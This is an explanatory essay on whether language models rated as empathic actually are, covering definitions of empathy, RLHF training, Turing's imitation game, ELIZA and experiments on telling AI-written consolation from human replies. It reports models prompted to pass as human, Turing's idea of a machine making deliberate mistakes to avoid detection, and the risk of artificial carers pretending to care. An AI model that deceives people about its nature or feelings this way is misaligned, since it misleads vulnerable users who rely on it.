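# Does being judged as empathic as a human, or more so, make a language model empathic?

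## What do people mean by empathy?

People use "empathy" to mean understanding another person's thoughts and feelings, sharing some of those feelings, or caring how things turn out for that person. Psychologists have long studied it as something that happens between human beings. The word is now also applied to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they answer people who write to them about grief, illness and loneliness. Surveys suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026). In many experiments, readers have rated the programs' replies as more empathic than replies by people. What those ratings show about the programs depends first on what the raters and the researchers mean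 by "empathy".

Suppose a woman writes that she went to visit her father, finally ready to tell him how much she cared about him, and found an ambulance at the house. He had died in his sleep. A friend and a language model each reply, and she rates the model's reply higher.

The bereavement is one of twenty painful situations used in an experiment by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Participants were asked to imagine themselves in each situation and choose between a reply by a person and one by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Across all the situations, the 152 participants in the first study rated the model's replies about 0.9 of a point higher on a seven-point scale. The readers knew which replies came from the model, and the human writers were undergraduate research assistants, not friends. The friend is still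 useful in the story because a friend makes it easier to see what we are asking for when we ask for empathy.

### Three components

We might be asking the friend to understand the woman. Cognitive empathy, or perspective taking, is working out what another person thinks or feels and why. A friend who understands her will see regret, and perhaps guilt, as well as sadness at her father's death, because she has also lost the conversation she was about to have. He could misread her, and he doesn't need to feel anything himself to understand her.

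Affective empathy, also called emotional empathy or experience sharing, is feeling something like what the other person feels, because they feel it. If the friend is low that day over troubles of his own, his mood matches hers, but he is not sharing her grief, since her grief didn't cause his mood.

Another sense of empathy is empathic concern, or compassion, which means caring about the other person's welfare and wanting to help. It requires a motive, and the best evidence of it may come after the reply, such as whether a friend calls a bereaved person again the following week, when the other condolences have stopped. Wenger and colleagues hold that a model can't share the person's feelings or have this motive, because it lacks emotional experience.

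Psychologists label these components differently, but Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found general agreement on the same three. A good friend usually has all three, which may be why we use one word for them. But a person can have one without the others. A swindler needs to read his victim's feelings well but doesn't need to care about her. A nurse on a cancer ward may care a great deal about her patients without sharing their fear, and might do the job worse if she did share it.

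The separation has some biological basis. The review *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (2026) links sharing another's emotion to brain regions such as the anterior insula and the amygdala, and reasoning about another's mind to a partly distinct network that includes the right temporoparietal junction, where two lobes of the brain meet. Either capacity can fail or improve without the other. So a reply that precisely identifies the woman's regret is at most evidence of cognitive empathy, and little evidence of the other two kinds, even when a human wrote it.

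### Why psychologists disagree over the word

Mark Davis, the psychologist who devised one of the most widely used empathy questionnaires, told the Association for Psychological Science, "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." This is partly because empathy is an abstract concept, like justice or intelligence. Hall and Schwartz, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, point out that such concepts are defined by consensus, and researchers who approach empathy from different directions have not reached one. Some of them wonder whether to keep using the word.

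Definitions of empathy differ from one work to the next. *Empathy* (2016) defines it as "the ability and tendency to share and understand others' internal states", which does not mention caring. Yaden, Giorgi and colleagues, in *Characterizing Empathy and Compassion Using Computational Linguistic Analysis*, use the word only for feeling what we believe others feel, and call caring compassion. By their definition the nurse has compassion but no empathy, while by the three-component definition she has one part of empathy and lacks another.

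*These Things Called Empathy*, by the psychologist Daniel Batson, distinguishes eight phenomena that people call empathy, and several can occur at once. Batson imagines lunch with a friend who begins to cry because she is losing her job. You feel sorry for her. You also feel anxious, because there has been talk of cuts where you work, and briefly relieved that it was not you. Being upset by her distress differs from being upset on her behalf, though either might make you cry.

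Members of the general public, like professionals, disagree widely about what empathy is, according to a study described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In many experiments with language models, participants rate how empathic a reply is without being given a definition, so two people who both choose six out of seven may be praising different things.

A more radical response is to define empathy by what it does. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* proposes studying the separate functions that empathy serves in different kinds of relationship, arguing that definitions imposed by researchers don't fit people's actual experience well. This approach is attractive because people do report feeling understood by chatbots. But whether a machine is empathic then depends largely on the definition chosen. A machine that serves certain functions for the recipient might qualify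 without anyone looking inside it, but serving those functions would not be enough if empathy includes a feeling.

### A proposal for more exact terms

In September 2026 Davis, Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues published *What We Talk About When We Talk About Empathy*, an attempt to create a vocabulary that different disciplines could share. The paper has fifteen authors, as the Social Science Research Institute's *'Expanding Empathy' series to explore morality, empathy and future research* notes, including a philosopher and a literary scholar. It traces much of the confusion about what empathy means to two old mistakes.

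The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (2025) gives an example from personality research, where the label "orderliness" covers the questionnaire items "I can never find anything" and "I do unexpected things", although the second may have more to do with spontaneity. According to the Association for Psychological Science's account of the paper, empathy researchers use one name for emotional contagion (catching another's mood), perspective taking and compassionate concern, which involve different psychological mechanisms. If a researcher shows that a model is good at inferring emotions and reports that it has "empathy", readers may conclude that it also cares.

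The jangle fallacy is the reverse mistake of assuming that different names refer to different things. In *The War for Kindness*, Jamil Zaki lists some of the overlapping names. Thinking about others' feelings is called "mentalizing", "cognitive empathy" and "theory of mind", while caring about them is called "empathic concern" and "motivational empathy". A reader who meets these terms in separate papers could easily count one finding several times. Zaki's list also shows how hard it is to group the terms. It includes "personal distress" among the names for sharing a feeling, yet the anxiety at Batson's lunch table is largely worry about one's own job.

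Davis and colleagues would keep "empathy" as an umbrella term, an "empathy universe", and have researchers use narrower terms whenever they make a claim. "Perspective taking" is generating an internal model of another person's thoughts or feelings. "Vicarious affect" is an emotional response that arises from observing a similar one in someone else. "Sympathy/compassion" is concern for another's well-being and a desire to relieve suffering. These match cognitive empathy, affective empathy and empathic concern closely enough for most purposes.

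It is too early to know whether the field will adopt the proposal. If it does, studies will be easier to compare, but researchers still won't be able to tell from written replies which of the three, if any, a machine has. All three terms refer to something that happens inside the one who empathises, and experiments on written replies examine only the text.

### Having it, expressing it, seeming to have it

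Across all three components, we can also distinguish having empathy, expressing it and being perceived as having it. People express empathy through words or acts that display understanding, shared feeling or care, whether or not they have them. Perceived empathy depends on how others judge the response.

Any of these can occur without the others. The friend may weep at the woman's message and be unable to write a reply. An undertaker may feel nothing when he sends a beautiful letter that he has already sent to hundreds of families. A brief "I'm here" may strike one reader as deep feeling and another as indifference.

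The experiment with the dead father shows the gap on the human side too. Wenger and colleagues told both their five research assistants and GPT-4o to write two responses to each situation, one expressing warm feelings of concern and another sharing in the person's experience. Each assistant wrote forty replies to imaginary sufferers, and we don't know whether any of them still felt a pang by the thirtieth. The readers were comparing expressions of empathy that both the assistants and GPT-4o had written on instruction.

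Even expressed empathy is hard to identify in a text. Researchers who build software to detect it use varied definitions, some tied to specific behaviours and others quite abstract. In *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling* (2025), Lahnala, Welch and colleagues tested how well such software transferred between tasks based on different theories of empathy. They found that differences in the definitions, and in how well the data could represent them, significantly affected performance.

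A rating scale records perceived empathy. Festor and colleagues, for example, had people judge relationship advice by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "The author seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee". Their items for shared emotion and for motivation also begin "The author seems to". The item for shared emotion asks whether the author seems to experience similar "emotions or situations", so a writer who mentions a past break-up might score well on it without feeling anything now.

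Some items on the scale Wenger and colleagues used are about the reply ("The response was empathetic"), and others are about the reader's own state ("Reading this response makes me feel cared for"). From their second study on, the researchers scored these separately, as empathy and as feeling heard. Neither score measures what goes on inside the replier. Participants also rated how much effort had gone into each reply, and they rated GPT-4o's effort higher than the students'. But they could judge only how much effort the text appeared to have taken, whatever effort might mean for a program.

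The ratings still have some value as evidence, just as a thermometer helps doctors detect an infection even though it measures only temperature. But inferring empathy from the ratings, like inferring an infection from a temperature, requires an argument.

### Two kinds of judge

It also matters who does the rating. A recipient rates a reply to their own trouble, while a third-party rater judges a reply to someone else's. Festor and colleagues used third-party raters, who scored advice about somebody else's threatened relationship. Wenger and colleagues' first three studies fall in between, because participants imagined that the trouble was their own. Their fourth study used recipients. In it, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives, good and bad, and 140 of them came back to rate replies to one or two of these.

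The woman knows whether regret really was the worst of it, so she can tell whether a reply understood her or only sounded understanding. An outsider can check the reply only against what she wrote. Only she knows whether she felt comforted. But she may be too upset to care about accuracy, while an outsider can calmly compare dozens of replies. Neither can observe what the replier thinks or feels. If a real friend had replied, the woman could at least draw on years of the friend's conduct, but she has no such evidence in experiments that use strangers' replies.

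### How a language model comes to write consoling text

A language model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers don't write rules for consolation into it, but train it on an enormous body of human writing, cut into short pieces called tokens (words or parts of words). At each point in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, it reduces −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. This quantity is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0.

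Human writers follow "I'm so sorry for your" with "loss" far more often than "lamp", and the network's predictions soon match this pattern. Longer passages are harder to predict. People who answer a message like the woman's often mention what she never got to say, so a network that picks up on this detail will predict their answers better than one that picks up only on the death. This training therefore favours something that at least resembles cognitive empathy.

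Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, thinks the result is less mysterious than it looks. In the Association for Psychological Science's article, Thornton compares it to a 1906 livestock fair where the statistician Francis Galton collected guesses at an animal's weight. Individual guesses were often far off, but their average was remarkably close. In Thornton's view, a model likewise smooths away the faults of individual consolers and gives its users "a synthesis of human empathy". This explains a good deal, but probably not everything. A model trained only to predict text can continue a sad message in any of the ways people do online, including with a brush-off or a joke, so its reply is a sample of what people write rather than an average of it.

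Further training pulls the model towards the kinder replies. Developers first train it on sample conversations in which the answers are of the kind they want. Then they show people two answers to the same message and ask which is better. From many such choices a second network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score *r*, such that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

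1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, judges should be equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A leads by one point, about 73% of judges should prefer it, and if it leads by two points, about 88% should. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In some versions, another model does part of the judging by following written principles.

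If the judges prefer a reply that names the woman's regret and asks what her father was like to one that says "sorry to hear that" and recommends a grief counsellor, the model will learn to write more replies like the first. The judges score words, and the procedure never measures whether the network feels or wants anything. Most of the judges are third parties paid to rate replies to other people's messages, although a user who clicks a thumbs-up adds a recipient's verdict. By the time a psychologist asks volunteers to rate a model's condolences, its developers have already shaped it with similar judgements.

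## Where does the idea of testing empathy by human judges come from?

The idea comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which opens with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". Turing, a British mathematician and pioneer of computing, thought that if he took those definitions from ordinary usage, he would be settling the question by something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He therefore replaced the question with one about a parlour game.

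### Turing's imitation game

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as he is when a man and a woman play. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator is comparing a machine with a human. This is roughly what people now mean by the Turing test.

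The players type their answers so that the interrogator can't see or hear them, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions. The interrogator may ask anything. In Turing's examples, he requests a sonnet, sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. The error may be deliberate, because Turing writes that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose so that its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic would not give it away. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

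Turing treated success in the imitation game as evidence of thinking, but he considered failure inconclusive. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail to pass as human.

Turing answered an objection from Professor Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse, although it could easily signal such feelings. Turing replied that by this standard a person can be sure only of his own mind, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts either. In practice we follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing could set feeling aside because he was asking about thinking, but that is harder to do in a test of empathy, since affective empathy is itself a feeling.

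He called the question he started with "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but admitted that he could not "altogether abandon" it, because people would disagree about whether the game was a fair substitute.

### ELIZA

The first program to make people feel understood was very simple. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could carry on a typed conversation. The program scans each sentence for a keyword, matches the sentence to a template, and rearranges the pieces into a reply. Weizenbaum compared it to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days", catches only the words "I am", and, wishing to seem sympathetic, asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The rule turns "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH may be. When the program finds no keyword, it replies with a stock remark or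 something it stored earlier.

ELIZA's best-known set of rules, called DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. This role suited a program with no knowledge of the world. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he answers "Tell me about boats", you assume he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum saw that speakers keep up their own sense of being understood by attributing knowledge and insight to the listener. He added that this sense may be illusory even when the listener is a person.

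Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time. When she asked to try it, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, took this as evidence of how well the program maintained "the illusion of understanding". The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. She knew she was talking to a machine, so it had not fooled her in Turing's sense. Her wish for privacy need not mean she felt understood, since people also want privacy when they write a diary. According to *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, retellings often seem to confuse her with the "young lady" whose conversation with the program Weizenbaum printed.

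Weizenbaum also had other cases to draw on. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes his later recollection of being startled at "how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. It also quotes a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum wrote that the maker of an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool some observers for some time. He proposed to measure the maker's success as the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on. A program that fooled everyone for five minutes would score the same as one that fooled half of them for ten.

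People felt understood by ELIZA, even though it followed rules anyone could read and plainly had no grasp of their troubles. It doesn't follow that every program that makes people feel understood grasps as little, and language models produce their replies in a very different way. Weizenbaum was less dismissive of machine understanding than his reputation suggests. He held that there is "no absolutely reliable test of understanding" even between people, and that understanding is always either good enough or not for a particular purpose. He disliked that DOCTOR kept the conversation going by concealing its misunderstandings. A later version asked a question when it lacked a fact. Based on the conversations he printed, Weizenbaum thought it fair to say that his newer programs had understood, within narrow limits, what people told them.

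### The empathy imitation game

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Howick, Morley and Floridi adapted Turing's substitution to empathy in *An Empathy Imitation Game*. They had in mind care robots such as Robear, which lifts patients, and Pepper, which organises sing-songs and makes gin and tonics, and chatbots such as Woebot, which tracks moods and offers tips. Some philosophers say these machines cannot empathise, because empathy requires a human mind. Howick and colleagues wanted to move the debate "from the abstract to the concrete".

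Howick and colleagues replace the question "can artificial carers be empathic?" with the question of whether a human user can distinguish the empathy an artificial carer shows from the empathy a human practitioner shows. The judges are the patients themselves rather than third-party raters. Patients fill in the Consultation and Relational Empathy measure (CARE) after a consultation with a human doctor and after one with an artificial carer. Howick and colleagues describe CARE as the most widely used and best-validated scale on which patients rate a practitioner's empathy. Its questions cover, among other things, whether patients felt understood, were given any hope and were seen as more than an illness. The researchers would adjust the wording slightly to suit robots as well as doctors, and critics of CARE are free to choose another scale.

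Then the researchers compare the scores. If the artificial carer scores lower, they conclude that it "fell short when it came to empathy". If the scores are similar, they may tentatively conclude that it was "(perceived to be) as good at empathizing as the human carer". The words in brackets limit this conclusion to little more than a restatement of the scores. The scores alone don't support the stronger claim that the artificial carer was as good at empathizing as the human. Howick and colleagues give no rule for when the machine scores higher.

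Unlike Turing's interrogator, who has to find out which player is the machine, the patients only give their carers marks, and they may already know that one of them is a robot. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person talks to a machine and doesn't notice or doesn't care what it is, and "aggressive probing" by an expert who knows where machines tend to fail. Patients have come for help and are unlikely to be suspicious, so their consultations will mostly be friendly conversations.

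Howick and colleagues argue that a key question for patients is whether the carer's behaviour makes them feel empathised with, so that they feel better and recover faster. In the archived text, they then write that the carer's inner state is more important than this behaviour, but that contradicts the rest of their argument and is almost certainly a slip.

They concede that their test inherits every objection to Turing's, especially that no such test can detect consciousness, which is a serious problem if "true" empathy requires a conscious being. They also accept that an artificial carer may deceive patients by pretending to care, store their private data or spread subtle biases. Even if it were safe, effective and empathic, it would not follow that anyone should use it, because it could disrupt people's jobs and may be unable to make some decisions about values. They expect such machines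 mostly to take over menial and administrative work, which would leave doctors more time for empathy. That is a sensible hope, but machines hardly need to pass an empathy test to do that work.

Howick and colleagues cite earlier experiments as groundwork. In one, thirty-one children who were having an intravenous line put in could tell robots with empathic programming from robots without it. In another, adults who read descriptions of robots could pick out the more empathic ones. These experiments compared robots only with other robots, so they don't show how a robot would compare with a nurse. They also cite a third study as evidence that people perceive empathy from robots, but that study recorded brain activity to measure the empathy people felt for a robot hand in pain.

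They also did not believe that bots would outperform "very empathic human clinicians" in the test. But they thought it reasonable to assume that the best artificial carers might outperform the worst human ones, since patients' ratings of practitioners range from exceptional to poor. To refute the first forecast, an experimenter would need to recruit very empathic clinicians and have their own patients do the rating. Showing that a model beats an average or hurried doctor would not refute it.

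### Four claims such a test might support

Suppose that patients give a chatbot the same scores as they give their doctors. There are at least four things that someone might conclude.

The definitional claim is that empathy is nothing more than being judged empathic under suitable conditions. A chatbot judged empathic under those conditions is therefore empathic, and no further question remains about whether it is. This claim is closely related to behaviourism, the view that having a mental state consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. Anyone who makes the claim has to specify the conditions, including who the judges are, how long they have and what they know.

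The evidential claim is that being judged empathic is good evidence of empathy, but not the same thing as empathy. Similarly, a jury's verdict is evidence that a man committed a burglary, but it doesn't make him a burglar, and the jury can be wrong.

Someone who makes the replacement claim drops the question of whether the chatbot has empathy and asks only how people judge it. Howick and colleagues propose this, at least when they keep the words in brackets.

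The last claim, the practical one, is that good effects on people justify using such systems, or calling them empathic, regardless of what happens inside them. *In praise of empathic AI* takes a similar approach. It sets aside the debate over whether language models are empathic and considers when their expressions of empathy help or harm people.

These claims are easy to confuse as long as the scores are high and nobody has examined how the chatbot works. Their differences become clear if an engineer finds that it contains only ELIZA's templates. A defender of the evidential claim should then withdraw the conclusion, because the templates explain the scores without any empathy. A defender of the definitional claim has to say that the templates are empathic, or that the consultations were too short to count as suitable conditions. Someone who had replaced the question has nothing to withdraw,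 because the discovery doesn't change the scores. A defender of the practical claim would want to know whether the patients got better.

### Does it help to change the question?

There are good reasons to ask whether people judge a model to be empathic instead of whether it is. Psychologists disagree about what empathy is, but a clinic could already compare patients' ratings of doctors and models on the CARE measure. This comparison also holds both to the same standard, since we call doctors empathic without inspecting their inner lives, and patients care about the result. Rapaport similarly defends Turing's original substitution for language models, arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent.

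Replacing one question with another makes sense only if the old one has no answer, or if the new one gives the same answer with less trouble. Turing gave the first reason for replacing "Can machines think?", but it is hard to believe that the question of whether someone is empathic has no answer. Suppose a patient gives her doctor top marks for years and then finds out that he despised her throughout. She has learned something, although she filled in every form honestly. So the question of whether he cared about her had an answer that her ratings didn't show.

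The same gap exists for machines. A 2020 article in The Next Web granted that people can perceive robots as caring and empathic, but pointed out that this differs from being caring, even if some patients don't mind. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* argues that to recognise another person, in the sense that matters to someone in need, a being must do so voluntarily, be capable of consciousness and stand in a mutual relationship with that person. It considers a chatbot's kind words less freely given than those of a man you are dangling off a skyscraper. One can dispute whether recognition needs all three conditions, or whether every chatbot lacks them, but CARE scores, however high, would not settle that dispute.

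Another difficulty is that the questionnaire asks, "How good was the practitioner at fully understanding your concerns?" To answer, patients must judge how well the carer understood them, which is part of the old question of whether the carer is empathic. The researchers then average these judgments. They have passed the old question on to the patients, who are in some ways worse placed to answer it, because they can't look inside the machine and may never have thought about how it works. Researchers could avoid this by asking only whether patients felt understood, but then they shouldn't expect to learn about the carer from the answers.

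A defender of the replacement might say that the meaning of "empathic" will change. Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", and Rapaport suggests that we may eventually stop caring whether an AI is "really" intelligent, just as we call phones smart although they aren't. This may well happen with "empathic", but we learned nothing about phones by calling them smart, and if "empathic" comes to mean "highly rated", a patient who wants to know whether anyone cares about her will need another word. Turing thought it absurd to settle what machines can do by surveying how people use words, and researchers who drop the brackets and call a carer empathic because of its average score come quite close to doing that.

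The replacement claim is therefore reasonable as a choice of what to study. It gives researchers a way to measure perceived empathy, which is worth measuring. To infer the carer's own empathy from those measurements, they would have to defend the definitional claim or the evidential claim.

### Indistinguishable or preferred?

Howick and colleagues ask whether patients can distinguish two kinds of carer, and propose to find out by comparing scores. Distinguishing carers and comparing their scores are different tests, and a machine can do well on one and badly on the other.

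Suppose that judges read pairs of replies to the same patient, one by a doctor and one by a language model, without being told which is which, and prefer the model's reply in 75% of the pairs. Then the two sets of replies differ in some way that the judges can detect. Someone who didn't know that a machine was involved could collect the preferred reply from each pair, and three quarters of that collection would be the model's.

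Yet the same judges may be hopeless at saying which reply came from the machine. Let *p* be the share of pairs in which they prefer the model's reply, and let *q* be the share in which they guess that the reply they prefer is the machine's. If they guess by the same habit whichever reply they prefer, their share of correct identifications is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With *p* at 0.75 and *q* at 0.5, this comes to 0.5. The judges have a clear preference, but they have no idea whether machines write better or worse consolation than doctors, so they identify the machine no more often than chance. If they believe that warmth is a human quality and *q* is only 0.2, they are right 35% of the time. The machine would then do very well in Turing's game, but its replies would still be distinguishable from the doctors', because anyone who reversed the judges' guesses would be right 65% of the time.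 If the judges come to suspect that the better reply is usually the machine's, and *q* rises to 0.9, they are right 70% of the time, even though the replies are the same.

Similar CARE scores would not show that patients can't distinguish a machine's empathy from a human's, either. A patient might give Pepper and a nurse the same marks without ever mistaking one for the other. Averages can also hide differences. If every patient gives the chatbot five out of seven, while half give the doctor three and half give her seven, the averages are equal but the patients' experiences differ. Much higher scores for the machine would show that patients can tell the two apart, so a machine that was a far better carer than any doctor would fail under the question Howick and colleagues substituted for the old one.

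Turing noted that a machine trying to pass for a human would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would give it away. Similarly, a machine trying to pass for a busy doctor might need to keep its replies short and forget details such as the name of the patient's husband. Training a model on people's preferences instead pushes it to write replies that people like better than the doctor's, if it can, even when this makes them easier to tell apart from the doctor's.

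The two results also support different arguments. If judges can't tell the replies apart, then nothing they can detect in the words justifies crediting the doctor with empathy and denying it to the model. A preference for the model's replies shows that the judges found something in them that they thought the doctor's lacked, so it doesn't establish the same parity. The difference might be insight into the patient's trouble, or it might only be length.

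## Can people tell a language model's empathic words from a human's?

When people read a supportive reply and guess whether a person or a language model wrote it, they often do only a little better than chance. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having thirteen therapists and ChatGPT 4.0 reply to eighteen short descriptions of couples in trouble. The example in ChatGPT's instructions was a depressed person whose partner keeps telling them to "snap out of it". The therapists had a month to write and knew they were competing against a machine. They voted for the best of one another's replies, while the research team picked the best of ChatGPT's. In March 2024, 830 Americans read one reply to each description, chosen at random from the two finalists, and guessed whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written it.

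The readers were right about 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, which means they called 48.8% of ChatGPT's replies human. The gap of about seven points between 56.1% and 48.8% shows how well they could tell the two apart. A reader who answered "human" every time would be right about every therapist's reply, but the gap would be zero.

Readers' accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the reply. For one couple, 75% of readers recognised ChatGPT's reply and 64% recognised the therapist's. For another, two thirds of the readers who saw the therapist's reply thought ChatGPT had written it. The contest also compared only each side's best work, so it didn't measure how well readers recognise a therapist's ordinary replies.

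Muthukumar (2025), in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, found a similar spread with thirty judges and older models, the January 2024 versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude. Health professionals and the two chatbots responded to nine scenarios, and for each one the judges picked which of two replies came from an AI. They were right about 60% of the time, but their success ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the scenario. Most of them spotted Claude when it assured a sick companion that it did not mind postponing their trip. The human writer admitted to having only been going "to please Jack" and looked forward to some family gossip. Only nine of the thirty judges spotted Claude when it helped a confused student. The human had written, "I think that you are struggling with this concept", which sounds stiffer than Claude's offer to go through it again.

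### Close to guessing is not the same as guessing

Suppose a judge is right 55% of the time on single replies, whoever wrote them. She looks as if she is guessing. Now give her 101 replies that all come from the same writer, who may be a person or a model. She guesses the source of each reply separately and then goes with the majority of her guesses. If her mistakes are independent of one another, the probability that the majority is right is

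Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies out of 101. This comes to about 84%. With eleven replies it would be about 63%, and with 301 about 96%. A judge who was really guessing would stay at 50% however many replies she read. So a success rate of 55% means that the replies do contain some sign of their source, and that she picks up a little of it each time.

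The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because a warm model will keep misleading a reader who believes that only humans are warm, however many of its replies she reads. Having more people judge a single reply is also different from having one person read more replies. Two thirds of readers misjudged the therapist's reply mentioned above, so a majority vote among 101 such readers would almost certainly be wrong too.

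The readers in the contest made nearly 15,000 guesses and were right about 54% of the time, which is too far from 50% to be luck. But they were judging only thirty-six replies. Their success on the eighteen couples, averaging the two replies to each, ranged from 41% to 69%. With so much variation, they might have done no better than chance with a different eighteen. Settling this would take more replies, because additional readers would still be judging the same thirty-six.

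### Why small tests find no difference

An experiment with few guesses can easily miss a real difference. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test held in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. The judges were right in seventeen of the thirty-six games, wrong in sixteen and undecided in three. The model passed by the criterion the researchers had set in advance. The judges were right in 52% of the games they decided, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 68%. The result is therefore consistent with guessing, but also with judges who would be right two times out of three over a longer series.

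An experimenter needs about 780 guesses to have an 80% chance of detecting a judge who is right 55% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, a result that isn't significant doesn't show that two sources are the same. To show that, the experimenter has to state beforehand the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then collect enough guesses to rule out anything larger.

### Instructions to sound human

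How well a model passes for a person depends heavily on its instructions. In Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024), *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, people and GPT-4 wrote advice to a friend whose relationship might be about to end. Some of the people were also told to make their text seem human, as was GPT-4 for some of its texts. New participants then rated each text on a scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written".

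The researchers summarised these ratings with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen human text was rated more human than a randomly chosen GPT-4 text, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if the ratings are no better than chance and 1 if they separate the texts perfectly. Without the extra instruction, the AUC was 0.83 in the first study and 0.88 in the next two. With it, the AUC fell to 0.62, 0.63 and 0.69. Each text's rating was an average over about three judges, so a single reader would probably do somewhat worse. The instruction made no significant difference to the human writers, who seem to have already sounded as human as they could.

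A model can also become easier to identify as a machine when it expresses more empathy. In the second study, judges distinguished GPT-4's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.88 when the texts were advice meant to console, but only 0.60 when they were plain descriptions of a relationship, written without the extra instruction. In a later study, Kleinberg and colleagues told GPT-4o to show understanding, shared feeling and care in its advice. Its texts then seemed less human, scoring 2.62 out of 5 compared with 3.02 without that request.

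Some GPT-4 texts did convince their judges. Festor and colleagues, whose experiments on relationship advice were described earlier, used the fifty GPT-4 texts and fifty human texts that judges had rated most human. All the writers, including GPT-4, had been told to sound human. The GPT-4 texts averaged 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.87 for the human texts. Both averages are probably too high, because only about three people judged each text, and a text could rank near the top partly because it happened to get generous judges.

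In general Turing tests, how often a model passes as human also depends on its instructions, though the participants were chatting, not asking for comfort. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), GPT-4 with its best instructions passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real people passed in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the figures were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. Judges are often suspicious of real people too, so we should compare a model's score with people's score, not with 50% or 100%.

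A later version of the test puts the person and the machine side by side, so 50% does mean that judges can't tell them apart. In Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, participants chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then said which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 56% when each model had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose GPT-4o, one of the baselines, 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA (23%).

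GPT-4.5 clearly won the game, but judges who are wrong that consistently are still detecting a difference between it and a person, so Llama 3.1 came much closer to being indistinguishable from one. In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, Jones explains that a key difficulty was "getting [the model] to not do stuff that ChatGPT does". The team wanted sentence fragments and the occasional typing error, but a model told to make errors tends to put one in every word. Fragments and occasional errors make a writer seem human but have little to do with whether the writer understands anyone.

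### Differences that readers miss

Judges may fail to tell two sources apart because the texts are alike or because the judges miss the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these explanations. They used short stories about irony, deception and misunderstanding, each followed by a question about what a character was thinking or doing. Answering such questions is closer to a test of cognitive empathy than to consolation. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that nobody could spot the model by its mistakes. Each of 3,824 people then saw one human answer and one model answer to the same question and made a single choice.

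The researchers measured the judges' success with *d*′, which is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the two apart. Against GPT-4, it was 1.36 (about 75% correct) when judges had to find the AI's answer and 1.10 (about 71%) when they had to find the human's. Against the August 2025 version of GPT-5, it fell to 0.77 (about 65%) and 0.27 (about 55%). The percentages assume a judge who favours neither position on the page. People found the newer model harder to detect but still did better than chance.

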